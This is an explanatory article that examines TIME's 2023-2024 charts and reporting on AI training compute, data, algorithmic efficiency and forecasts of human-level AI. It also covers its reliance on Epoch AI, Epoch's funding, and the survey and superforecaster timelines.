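# TIME's charts and reporting on AI computing power and the pace of AI progress

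## What did TIME publish, and whose data did it use?

There is no agreed unit for how capable an AI system is, so researchers who study the pace of progress often measure what developers put into their systems instead, usually computing power, training data and better methods. On August 2, 2023, the American news magazine TIME published *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, in which Henshall (2023) argued that AI capabilities rise predictably with these inputs, and that fast progress would therefore continue for at least the next few years.

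The main follow-ups appeared within sixteen months:

- January 19, 2024: Henshall (2024), in *When Might AI Outsmart Us?*, compared forecasts of when AI might match people.
- June 3, 2024: Henshall (2024), in *The Billion-Dollar Price Tag of Building AI*, reported a study of training costs.
- June 5, 2024: Henshall (2024), in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, profiled Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI.
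- August 2, 2024: Ferguson and Levin (2024), in *Is AI About to Run Out of Data?*, an opinion essay, used the history of oil to argue that a data shortage would not stop AI.
- November 21, 2024: Booth (2024), in *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*, examined reports that larger models were bringing smaller gains.

All of these except the oil essay draw on Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that collects data on AI models and studies trends in AI. In 2023 it was still called Epoch.

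### The quantities in the charts

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Researchers measure training compute as the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. A high-end graphics card running at full capacity for a year completes about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to *Scaling up* (2025), an explainer from Our World in Data, a website that publishes data on long-run trends. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about as many as 19,000 such cards would complete in a year. FLOPS usually means floating-point operations per second, a measure of speed, and Henshall used it in that sense when he compared chips with the human brain.

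Training data are the examples a system learns from. Developers measure a language model's training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three English words make about four tokens, so a 750-word news story is about 1,000 tokens. According to Our World in Data's figures, GPT-4 learned from almost 13 trillion tokens, more than 2,000 times the text of the English Wikipedia.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute or data a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Suppose a model needs 1,000 units of compute to reach some test score, and nine months later a better training method reaches the same score with 500. Efficiency has doubled, so a developer who still uses the full 1,000 units gets a result that would have needed 2,000 under the old method. Henshall took the nine-month doubling time from Epoch's research in 2023.

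Scaling laws are measured relationships between a model's prediction error (for a language model, roughly how badly it guesses the next word) and its compute, data and size. They usually take the form of a power law. With an illustrative exponent of −0.05, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11 percent. Lower prediction error does not translate smoothly into useful skills. Early language models struggled with three-digit addition, and larger ones managed it easily once they reached a certain size, although Our World in Data adds that some researchers attribute such jumps to the choice of test metric.

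The doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. If it is *d* months, the quantity is multiplied by 2^(12/*d*) each year. Our World in Data reports that training compute doubled every 24 months before 2010 and every six months after. Doubling every 24 months multiplies compute by 1.4 in a year and 32 in a decade, while doubling every six months multiplies it by 4 in a year and about a million in a decade.

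An ordinary chart cannot show growth of that kind legibly. Sevilla told Booth that GPT-4 took something like 100 times the compute of its predecessor, GPT-3. On an ordinary axis one metre tall with GPT-4 at the top, GPT-3 would sit a centimetre above the bottom, and nearly everything older would be too low to distinguish from zero. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the marks for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Steady exponential growth becomes a straight line, and a change of pace like the one around 2010 appears as a bend. However, large errors look small on this scale. A dot plotted at five times its true value is only seven-tenths of a tenfold step too high.

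### How Epoch AI began

Epoch AI grew out of a spare-time reading project. Sevilla, who was 28 when Henshall profiled him, had studied mathematics and computer engineering in Madrid and began a doctorate in AI at the University of Aberdeen in 2020. While pandemic restrictions kept him at home, he noticed that nobody was systematically tracking trends in machine learning. He recruited Pablo Villalobos, who had once heard him give a talk on AI at their old high school, and they went through hundreds of academic papers, logging how much compute and data each significant model had used. Sevilla paused his doctorate and put out a call for volunteers. The group published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* in early 2022, looked for donors, and became an organization that April.

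Henshall wrote that the volunteers had documented the inputs of "every significant AI model ever created". The founders claimed less in *Announcing Epoch*, their 2022 launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where they described compute figures for more than 100 models. According to the post, Epoch's mission was to clarify when and how AI would become transformative, meaning that its wide use would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The trend figures were to supply the parameters of forecasting models.

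The profile opens with Henshall asking readers to imagine a world that responded to global warming by relying on the hunches of pundits and chief executives instead of climate models. He thought AI was more or less in that position. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected human-level systems in the "reasonably close-ish future", while Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, expected a long wait. Sevilla said he wanted to do for AI what the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus had done for the economics of climate change. That is a fair ambition, but the comparison overstates the evidence behind AI forecasting. Many separate groups build climate models and compare them, while the trends in TIME came largely from one group with 13 employees.

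Governments had begun to use the work by then. Henshall named the Dutch government's vision on generative AI and a report on the safety of advanced AI commissioned by the UK government, both of which cite Epoch. He also mentioned the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI, which set thresholds of training compute above which stricter rules apply. His only evidence on that point was a testimonial from Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a think tank, who told him that the database had been invaluable to policymakers and that no other in the world was as exhaustive and rigorous. Henshall disclosed that Heim was one of Epoch's seven founders and was still affiliated with it, but he quoted no assessment of Epoch from anyone without a tie to it.

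### From a research paper to a chart in TIME

Each dot on the 2023 compute chart is based on a developer's paper about a model. These papers often give the model's size and the amount of training data, and sometimes the hardware, but seldom the total compute, so Epoch's researchers calculate it. One method multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of training tokens and then by six, because training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The other method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the length of the training run, and the fraction of their capacity used.

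OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, so estimates of its compute have to rely on indirect evidence. Fortune (2024) noted outside reports ranging from 1 trillion to 1.8 trillion parameters. Epoch's researchers expect most of their compute estimates to be right within a factor of 2, or within a factor of 5 for recent models with undisclosed numbers, such as GPT-4. On that basis, the true figure for GPT-4 could lie between 4.2 × 10²⁴ and about 10²⁶ FLOP.

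Our World in Data republishes Epoch's datasets as interactive charts. The credit line on one of them, *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2024), reads "with minor processing", so the numbers are still essentially Epoch's. Henshall built his compute chart from Our World in Data's version of the data. He called the GPT-4 figure "estimated" in his text but gave no margin of error.

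A fivefold error hardly matters for the long trend. Training compute grew by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁹ between the Perceptron Mark I of 1957 and GPT-4, and at a doubling time of six months, such an error amounts to about 14 months of growth. But it would matter a good deal to a reader who used the chart to rank two recent models.

### One group behind most of the numbers

Sevilla appears to be the only researcher Henshall interviewed for the 2023 article. Henshall took the remarks of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, from a Senate hearing and a podcast, and those of Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, from another podcast. Epoch's papers supplied the rate of algorithmic progress and the warning that developers might run out of good text. Epoch therefore supplied the evidence on all three inputs, and Sevilla, its director, interpreted it. Henshall wrote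 that "experts including Sevilla" expected rapid progress to continue, but the other experts he quoted on the outlook worked for companies building the systems.

TIME's later articles relied on Epoch to varying degrees. In January 2024, Henshall presented a model by Epoch alongside two surveys from other organizations and spoke to people at all three. In the cost article, he quoted only one of the study's five authors, Ben Cottier of Epoch. The first version said all five were at Epoch, which TIME corrected because two were at Stanford University. Booth spoke to five outside experts, two of them from Epoch, and included the views of critics of scaling such as the author Gary Marcus. Henshall also linked to the 2023 article to support his statement that training compute had grown predictably for 70 years, and Ferguson and Levin's essay, which cites no work by Epoch, links to it as further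 reading.

A reader who checked TIME's figures against other publications would probably have found Epoch's data again. In April 2024 Fortune reported that the compute behind the most capable new models had doubled roughly every six months since the early 2010s. Its sources were the group's 2022 paper and Sevilla, who said that the trend had held. Our World in Data gives the same rate from the same dataset. Their agreement doesn't strengthen the estimate, since they all report one measurement. However, TIME had few alternatives. In *What is Epoch?*, Sevilla (2025) wrote that he knew of no other organization in Epoch's niche. The founders released their dataset with the 2022 paper, so outsiders can check an entry against its source if the developer published enough information, but for GPT-4 they have to rely on Epoch's judgement.

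### Who pays for Epoch's work

Most of Epoch's donated money comes from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, which now operates as Coefficient Giving. *Epoch Impact Report 2022* records an initial grant of $1.96 million from the foundation. By October 2026 it had given about $47.8 million, some 96 percent of the donations with a stated amount in Epoch AI's *Our funding*, which covers gifts of $70,000 or more. In August 2023, when the charts appeared, its share was about 99 percent. Epoch's founders wrote in *Announcing Epoch* that they collaborated closely with the foundation and took advice from Tom Davidson, a member of its staff. None of TIME's articles names the foundation, and in the profile Henshall wrote only of "philanthropic donors".

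The earliest contracts with AI companies that Epoch AI lists date from 2024, so going by that list they could not have influenced the 2023 charts, though Epoch may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. Its clients and partners since then include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, as well as the UK government, the EU AI Office and the investment firm Bridgewater. Epoch's stated policy is to do no lobbying, disclose industry sponsorship of its research, and seek full editorial independence over what it publishes. It also invests some of its own funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, so it has a financial interest in the boom it measures.

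The disclosure policy followed a failure involving FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics for which OpenAI commissioned 300 questions. Epoch AI explained in January 2025, in a notice listed on its *Jaime Sevilla* page, that OpenAI owns these questions and can see them and their solutions, except for the solutions to a holdout set of 50.

While the work was under way, Epoch told contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they asked. Sevilla later called this a mistake and acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had lowered confidence in its models' scores on the test. xAI later paid for the assessment in Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, but Epoch kept full editorial control, and its evaluator wrote that some of the performance charts in xAI's launch post were misleading.

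## How did the 2023 charts support the claim that progress would continue?

One of the four charts in the August 2023 article compared the test scores of AI systems with human performance, and the other three dealt with compute, data and algorithms. Henshall used them to make an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Compute, data and algorithms drive what AI systems can do.
2. All three have grown or improved for decades.
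3. All three will probably keep doing so for at least the next few years.
4. AI systems will therefore keep getting more capable, and quickly.

The charts mainly support the claim about past growth. They give weaker support to the claim that the inputs drive ability. Test scores rose over the same years as the inputs, but so did many other things. No chart could show that growth would continue, so Henshall relied on expert opinion for that claim.

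### What the charts plotted

Our World in Data publishes the series behind the compute and data charts. *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) gives each system's estimated training compute in petaFLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP). *Datapoints used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) gives the number of examples each system learned from.

The comparison with human performance often uses a single test to represent a whole ability. Our World in Data uses MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for handwriting recognition, ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for image recognition, and GLUE, a group of tasks, for language understanding. "Image recognition" is a generous label for sorting photographs into fixed categories.

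Algorithmic progress is harder to chart because researchers have to infer it. Henshall linked to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, which plots what it would take to match well-known image classifiers in different years. According to the caption, the curves are a model's predictions and may go beyond the range in which the model is valid.

### Sixty-five doublings of compute

The Perceptron Mark I of 1957 could learn whether a card had a mark on its left or right side, and its training took about 700,000 operations. The increase from that to GPT-4's total, a factor of 3 × 10¹⁹, amounts to about 65 doublings in 66 years. (TIME originally put the gap at more than 70 years and later corrected it.)

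That averages out at one doubling a year, but the pace increased around 2010. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected 123 milestone systems and fitted exponential trends to them. It found a doubling time of 21.3 months before 2010 and 5.7 months afterwards for models of ordinary size. At those rates, compute would have doubled about 30 times in the 53 years to 2010 and about 28 times in the 13 years from then to GPT-4. The remaining seven or so doublings, a factor of roughly 130, are consistent with the paper's finding that from late 2015, starting with the Go program AlphaGo, large companies trained some models with about a hundred times the compute of the main trend.

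Henshall wrote that something changed around 2010. Sevilla's explanation was that people realized bigger models would not bring the diminishing returns most had assumed, and that developers then began to spend heavily.

He did not mention that the largest models seemed to be on a slower trend. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the compute for these models doubled every 9.9 months, though they had only 16 of them and thought the difference might be noise. The difference matters for a forecast because, over five years, a doubling time of 5.7 months multiplies compute by nearly 1,500, while one of 9.9 months multiplies it by about 67.

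Epoch AI later calculated that fourfold annual growth from GPT-3 would have put the largest model of March 2023 at 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of GPT-4's estimated compute. Doubling every 9.9 months would have given only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the faster trend came closer to the estimate.

Sevilla and colleagues also cited dissenting views that TIME left out. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov had argued that growth had stalled, because GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as the largest model of 2017. In 2022 Lohn and Musser concluded that cost, hardware supply and engineering made the pace unsustainable, and that a slowdown might already have begun. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, so the slowdown had not arrived by 2023, though Lohn and Musser's point about cost was still unresolved.

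### A billion data points or a trillion?

The article's worst numerical error is its figure for LLaMA's training data. Henshall wrote that the Perceptron learned from six data points and LLaMA, a language model Meta released in 2023, from around one billion, "a more than 160-million fold increase". But Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) report in *LLaMA* that they trained the two smaller versions on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. At three words to every four tokens, 1.4 trillion tokens are about a trillion words, so TIME's figure is too low by a factor of about a thousand. The error understates the growth the chart was meant to show, so correcting it helps the argument.

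A more basic problem with the comparison is that a data point is an image in vision, a word in language and a timestep in games. Our World in Data cautions that systems are directly comparable only within one domain. The first entry in its chart is Theseus, a robotic mouse that Claude Shannon built in 1950, whose 40 data points were walls it had bumped into. The ratio of a trillion words to 40 walls or six cards therefore has no strict meaning.

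A growth rate for language alone avoids this problem. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) found that language datasets had been doubling every 15.8 months, or growing about 70 percent a year. That is fast, but much slower than the growth of compute.

Henshall's breakdown of LLaMA's sources is accurate but incomplete. He gave 67 percent for Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and 4.5 percent each for Wikipedia and the code-hosting site GitHub. These are shares of the text used in training, counting repeats. Training went through the Wikipedia text more than twice but used only part of the GitHub code. Another 15 percent came from C4, a separately filtered version of Common Crawl, so about 82 percent of the training text came from Common Crawl.

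### How Epoch measured better algorithms

Epoch's nine-month doubling time for algorithmic efficiency concerned only image recognition, a limit Henshall did not mention. The figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), which studied about a hundred systems that sort ImageNet photographs into categories.

They looked for a formula that would predict each system's accuracy from its compute, its training data and its year of publication. Leaving out random noise, the fitted version is:

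- accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)
- C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)
- D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Compute and data are expressed as multiples of the amounts used for AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. Because the formula multiplies the two fractions, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. The year terms represent algorithmic progress, meaning whatever made later systems better than would be expected from their compute and data.

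For AlexNet, the year and logarithm terms are all zero, so the predicted accuracy is 0.71 × 0.86, or 61 percent. Its actual score was about 63 percent. Doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107, to C, which raises the prediction to 62.5 percent. Algorithmic progress adds 0.159 to C each year, so it matches a doubling of compute in about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on resampled data and got an average of 8.95 months.

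The estimated doubling time of nine months has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 25 months. Doubling every nine months multiplies the value of a given amount of compute by 2^(12/9), or 2.5, each year. The yearly multiple would be 8 with a 4-month doubling time and 1.4 with a 25-month one. TIME printed the nine-month figure without the interval. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant pace and warned that they could not tell from their data whether the pace had changed.

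Progress in other fields has been uneven. An earlier OpenAI study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. In translation, a newer design beat an older one after three years with 61 times less compute, a halving about every six months. The halving time also depends on the target accuracy. Using their own model, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated a halving time of 7.7 months at 60 percent accuracy and less than one month at 88 percent.

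The nine-month figure later proved to be a fair guide to language models. A 2024 study of these models, by a team that included both researchers, found a halving time of about eight months. The study is quoted in a comment on the forum version of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*.

Henshall also wrote that more than three quarters of past algorithmic progress had gone to make up for shortfalls in compute. Erdil and Besiroglu's comparison of 11 pairs of older and newer classifiers supports this figure. Better use of compute accounted for 80 to 92 percent of the algorithmic contribution in every pair. The gain from better use of data was too small to distinguish statistically from zero. The study measured only where the gains appeared, although Henshall's wording suggests that researchers had directed their efforts at compute.

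### Putting compute and algorithms together

The effects of more compute and better algorithms multiply. If developers use four times as much compute each year and better algorithms make each unit 2.5 times as effective, effective compute grows tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three years. Given the confidence interval for algorithmic gains, the annual multiple could be between about 5.6 and 32.

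LLaMA provides a rough check from outside image recognition. Training its 13-billion-parameter version took about 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is a quarter of GPT-3's total, yet Touvron and colleagues found that it beat GPT-3 on most tests. The models appeared 33 months apart. A nine-month doubling time would predict about a thirteenfold reduction in training compute over that period, which is compatible with the reduction of at least fourfold found here.

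The multiplication assumes that better algorithms would keep arriving and keep working, whatever happened to compute. As a reason to doubt this, Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy gave a modern type of image classifier no more compute than a network from 1989 had used, and it performed poorly. Some improvements help only at large scale, so slower growth in compute could also reduce the gains from algorithms.

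### Why the inputs were expected to keep growing

A common objection to extrapolating trends is that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids", in the words of the Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts exponential and then flattens. Sevilla's forecast allowed for such a slowdown. He told Henshall that compute would keep growing at its fast rate until adding more improved performance too little to justify the extra spending. After that, it would grow only as fast as Moore's law made it cheaper.

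If the price of compute halves every two years, a fixed budget buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year. To get four times as much, a developer has to nearly triple its spending every year, and Altman said GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million. Once budgets stopped growing, effective compute would rise about 3.5-fold a year instead of tenfold, if algorithms kept improving at the same rate. The article didn't say when, or at what level of spending, budgets would stop growing, although its conclusion about "at least the next few years" depends on it.

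Data was the input with the most obvious limit. Henshall reported Epoch's prediction that developers would run out of high-quality language data by 2026. Villalobos and colleagues made this prediction by comparing the growth of training sets with the stock of text that had passed some filter for usefulness, such as peer review for scientific papers or upvotes for web pages. They added up the text in digitized books, papers and public code and assumed that these made up 30 to 50 percent of a good dataset. They estimated the stock at about 9 trillion words, with a range from 4.6 to 17 trillion, growing by 4 to 5 percent a year.

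The largest training sets already held about 2 trillion words in October 2022. If they doubled every 15.8 months, they would pass 9 trillion in a little under three years. The paper's own simulation put the median date in mid-2024 and the end of its 90 percent interval in late 2025. Some inputs were guesses, and the appendix includes the remark "But I don't trust this estimate" after one figure for annual book publication.

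TIME left out the caveats in the summary its article linked, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022). In it, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues called their own assumptions unrealistic because they had ruled out any major gain in data efficiency. They put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at only about 20 percent, based on a poll of members of their own team. Epoch later moved the likely date for using up high-quality text to 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*.

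Henshall contrasted the prediction with the views of developers, who he said were less concerned. Sutskever thought there was still plenty of data left, and Amodei saw "maybe a 10% chance" that a shortage would interrupt scaling. The two sides were closer than Henshall's contrast suggests, since Amodei's 10% is not far from Epoch's 20%, though he gave no end date. Sevilla, a co-author of the projection, also told TIME that a shortage would not stop progress.

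He reasoned that data had never been the bottleneck before, so developers had probably overlooked many easy ways to use it more efficiently, such as making better use of low-quality text. This is plausible, but the historical record can't confirm it. Henshall suggested that algorithmic progress might shift towards data efficiency once data ran short, but the study he relied on had found no clear gain in data efficiency. That could mean few people had tried, or that such gains are hard to find.

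### Do growing inputs bring growing ability?

Even if all three inputs kept growing, ability might not keep pace. LLaMA illustrates the problem well, because Meta trained several sizes of the model in much the same way. The largest version took about 14 times as much compute as the smallest. Touvron and colleagues reported these scores, in percent:

| Test | Smallest LLaMA | Largest LLaMA | Gain in points |
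|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 79.8 | 82.8 | 3.0 |
| SIQA (social common sense) | 48.9 | 52.3 | 3.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge, no examples given) | 50.0 | 68.2 | 18.2 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 11.0 | 50.9 | 39.9 |

The same increase in compute raised scores by 40 points on one test and 3 on another, and a reader who knew only the inputs could not have predicted which test would improve more.

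Test scores can also flatten as they approach the maximum, which affects any chart that compares AI with people. If a system starts at 50 percent and halves its errors each year, its next scores are 75, 87.5 and 93.75 percent. The curve levels off even though errors keep falling at the same rate. The usual remedy is a harder test. According to *Technical Performance*, a review by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), leading models gained 30 percentage points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, which its makers designed to be hard for AI. But a ceiling can't explain the SIQA result, because the larger model still got almost half the questions wrong.

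Scaling laws offer a better answer, and one that Henshall did not discuss. They track error instead of score. Erdil and Besiroglu show that when accuracy is high, their formula reduces to roughly

error ≈ A/compute^0.154 + B/data^0.063,

where A and B shrink as algorithms improve. Ten times the compute cuts the first term by about 30 percent, and the next tenfold increase cuts what remains by 30 percent again. In proportional terms the returns are constant, which may be what Sevilla meant when he said they did not diminish. In money they diminish steeply, since each further cut costs ten times as much as the one before and removes less error. This is also why he expected spending to level off eventually.

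The formula also implies that growth in compute alone is not enough. If data stops growing and algorithms do not make better use of it, the second term stays the same no matter how much compute a developer buys. The case for continued progress therefore depended on the data problem being solvable, and TIME's only evidence on whether it could be solved was the opinions of Sevilla, Sutskever and Amodei.

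The article ended with Amodei's warning to the Senate that within two to three years AI could give many people scientific know-how that even experts lacked, enabling them to "wreak havoc". He was predicting particular skills in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, whereas scaling laws forecast average error. They could therefore support his expectation of rapid improvement, but not his date for those skills.

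## How did TIME compare predictions of human-level AI?

Amodei's estimate of two to three years was one of many, and Henshall compared several in January 2024. He opened with a failed prediction from 1960, when the economist Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Company leaders were now making almost equally bold predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform any task a human can. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave it a 50 percent chance by 2028, and Altman thought it could arrive in four or five years. Henshall checked these claims against a model built by Epoch, a survey of AI researchers, and a tournament for people with strong forecasting records.

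### From a scaling law to a date

Older forecasts compared computers with the brain. Henshall cited estimates of the brain's computing power that differ by a factor of a million, which makes such comparisons hard to use. Epoch's "direct approach" leaves the brain out. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, asked how much compute a language model would need before an expert could no longer tell its writing from a person's. The calculation has five steps:

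1. A scaling law gives the model's prediction error as E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because human text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the model's excess error.
2. The excess error measures how much evidence an average token gives a judge that a machine wrote the text. An ideal judge who wants 90 percent confidence needs about 2.2 units of evidence (the natural logarithm of 9). If each token supplies 0.001 units, that takes about 2,000 tokens.
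3. Human judges are slower. Epoch's central guess is that they need 53 times as much text, or about 100,000 tokens in this example.
4. The model counts as transformative once a human judge would need roughly the length of a scientific paper, or more, to catch it.
5. Epoch compares the compute this requires with the compute developers will probably have, given trends in spending, chips and algorithms. It runs the simulation many times, and the share of runs in which developers have enough by a given year is the probability for that year.

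Henshall reported the result as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2025 and 50 percent by 2033.

Only part of this estimate is based on measurement. In Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, the 80 percent range for the length of text in step 4, 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and the guess about human judges both come from a poll of Epoch's own staff. The compute estimate is very sensitive to these numbers. Under the scaling law, ten times the compute cuts the excess error by about 30 percent, so the judge needs only 1.4 times as much text. For the judge to need ten times as much text, compute must increase about three million times. The range for text length alone therefore spans about 13 powers of ten in compute. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to narrow the guess about judges, in which volunteers would uncover a text word by word and stop when they were 90 percent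 sure who or what had written it.

The method also assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence", so that a model whose papers pass for real science can do a scientist's work. Henshall illustrated the objection to this assumption with the film *A Beautiful Mind*, noting that nobody thinks Russell Crowe would have become better at mathematics by giving a better performance as the mathematician John Nash. Epoch's researchers replied that the analogy misrepresents language models, which they said learn to reason as they grow and do not just imitate reasoning. Henshall noted that other researchers thought it unclear whether current models reason at all.

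The reply is convincing if the test is strict enough. Crowe spoke lines that someone else had written, whereas the model must produce long, new texts for a judge who may have tools and unlimited time. An actor who kept inventing theorems that Nash's colleagues accepted would be a mathematician. But the calculation requires only imperfect imitation. Excess error is averaged over all tokens, and one false step in a proof adds very little to it, so the strength of the reply depends largely on whether the judge would notice that step.

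Barnett and Besiroglu describe the compute requirement as an upper bound because a machine can excel at a task without resembling a human, as when a Go program wins with moves no person would play. Epoch adjusted for this by moving its estimates closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, so that a requirement of 10³² became 10³⁰, though the size of that adjustment is another judgement call.

Epoch's staff expected transformative AI later than the model predicted, as Tamay Besiroglu, then its associate director, told Henshall for the January article. Henshall's June 2024 TIME profile of Sevilla at first wrongly reported that the nearest staff prediction was only a year away. TIME corrected the article the next day to say that the predictions ranged from a decade to a century away. The earliest staff prediction was therefore about 2034, a year after the model's 50 percent date.

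### The researchers' two answers

AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, ran the survey in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues in the previous year. For each milestone, a respondent gave three estimates, each pairing a year with a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's three estimates and averaged the curves.

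One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The average forecast put the chance of reaching it at 10 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047. The 50 percent date had been 2060 in the 2022 survey, and it had moved by only one year in the six years before that.

Henshall reported the fall from 2060 to 2047 but left out the survey's other question about full automation, which was when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The 774 researchers who answered it put the 50 percent date at 2116. The figure was easy to find, since it is in the paper's abstract and AI Impacts pointed out the very different answers to the two questions in its announcement.

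The two dates are hard to reconcile, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every job. Yet the gap has exceeded 60 years in all three surveys since 2016, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have considered when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

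A smaller change in wording also affected the answers. Half the respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, and the other half were given years and asked for probabilities. The first group's answers put a 50 percent chance of machines that can do every task at 17 years away (2040), and the second group's put it at 34 years away (2057). That 17-year gap is larger than the 14 years between the survey's estimate of 2047 and Epoch's of 2033. The shift to earlier dates since the 2022 survey looks more reliable, because both surveys combined the two wordings and even the 34-year answer was sooner than the combined 37 years of 2022.

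The journal version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), includes a third estimate. Respondents said how far their own area of AI had advanced towards human level since they started working in it, and the team projected that pace forward. At that pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. This is much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 for all occupations, but it gives the earlier date only modest support, because each answer covers one specialty and the projection assumes a steady pace.

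### The superforecasters

Henshall's third source came from research on forecasting. The social scientist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 experts between 1984 and 2003 and found that they were often no better than chance. In a later competition run by a US intelligence agency, his team identified "superforecasters", people whose predictions were consistently more accurate than average.

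In 2022 Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who tried to persuade one another with written arguments. One question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. The median forecasts among 31 superforecasters were a 1 percent chance by 2030, 21 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2100.

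Nobody in that list gave a date for a 50 percent chance, so the 2070 in TIME's comparison must be an interpolation. It is reasonable, because the probability reaches 50 percent in 2070 if the yearly chance is constant after 2050, and in 2077 if we draw a straight line between the last two points.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Henshall that superforecasters had been reasonably accurate up to about two years ahead, but that it was unclear whether they were also accurate on longer-range questions, such as when AGI will arrive. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a summary of the tournament's AI results, includes the same caveat.

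### Three dates for three events

TIME's chart put the three forecasts side by side:

| Forecast | Made in | Event | 50 percent date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's model | 2023 | AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution | 2033 |
| Survey of researchers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 |
| Superforecasters | June to October 2022 | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 2070 |

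Henshall also wrote that the "median expert" expected AGI before 2048. This matches "by 2047", but the date is the midpoint of an averaged curve, not any particular expert's view.

The predicted date can depend more on the event being forecast than on who forecasts it. After the tournament, the superforecasters also estimated the chance of transformative AI, defined in that question as world output rising more than 15 percent above its previous peak in a single year. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives their median estimate as 3.75 percent by 2070, the year by which TIME showed them giving AGI a 50 percent chance. If the chart had used transformative AI, which is closer to the event Epoch forecast, the superforecasters' date would have been much later.

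It is less clear how Epoch's event compares with the survey's. Besiroglu thought that transformative AI was harder to achieve than AGI. If so, Epoch's model would put AGI before 2033, and the gap between its date and the researchers' would be wider than the chart suggests. However, the model's actual threshold is convincing scientific writing, while the survey required machines to outperform people at every task, including physical ones such as wiring a house.

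The forecasts were also made at different times. The superforecasters finished in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the researchers answered a year later. The 2022 survey, held in the same summer as the tournament, gave 2060, only ten years before the superforecasters' date. More than half of the 23-year gap in TIME's chart could therefore come from the unusually eventful year between the two forecasts.

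For these reasons the three dates cannot be averaged into a best guess. They show that people who project trends forward reach earlier dates than people who doubt the trends will last. Hadshar tested this with Epoch's model, which at the time gave a median of 2036. With the superforecasters' own expectations for spending and algorithmic progress as inputs, it gave 2065. The most important difference between the inputs was the growth of spending on the largest training runs, which Epoch put at 34 to 91 percent a year and the superforecasters at 6 to 11 percent.

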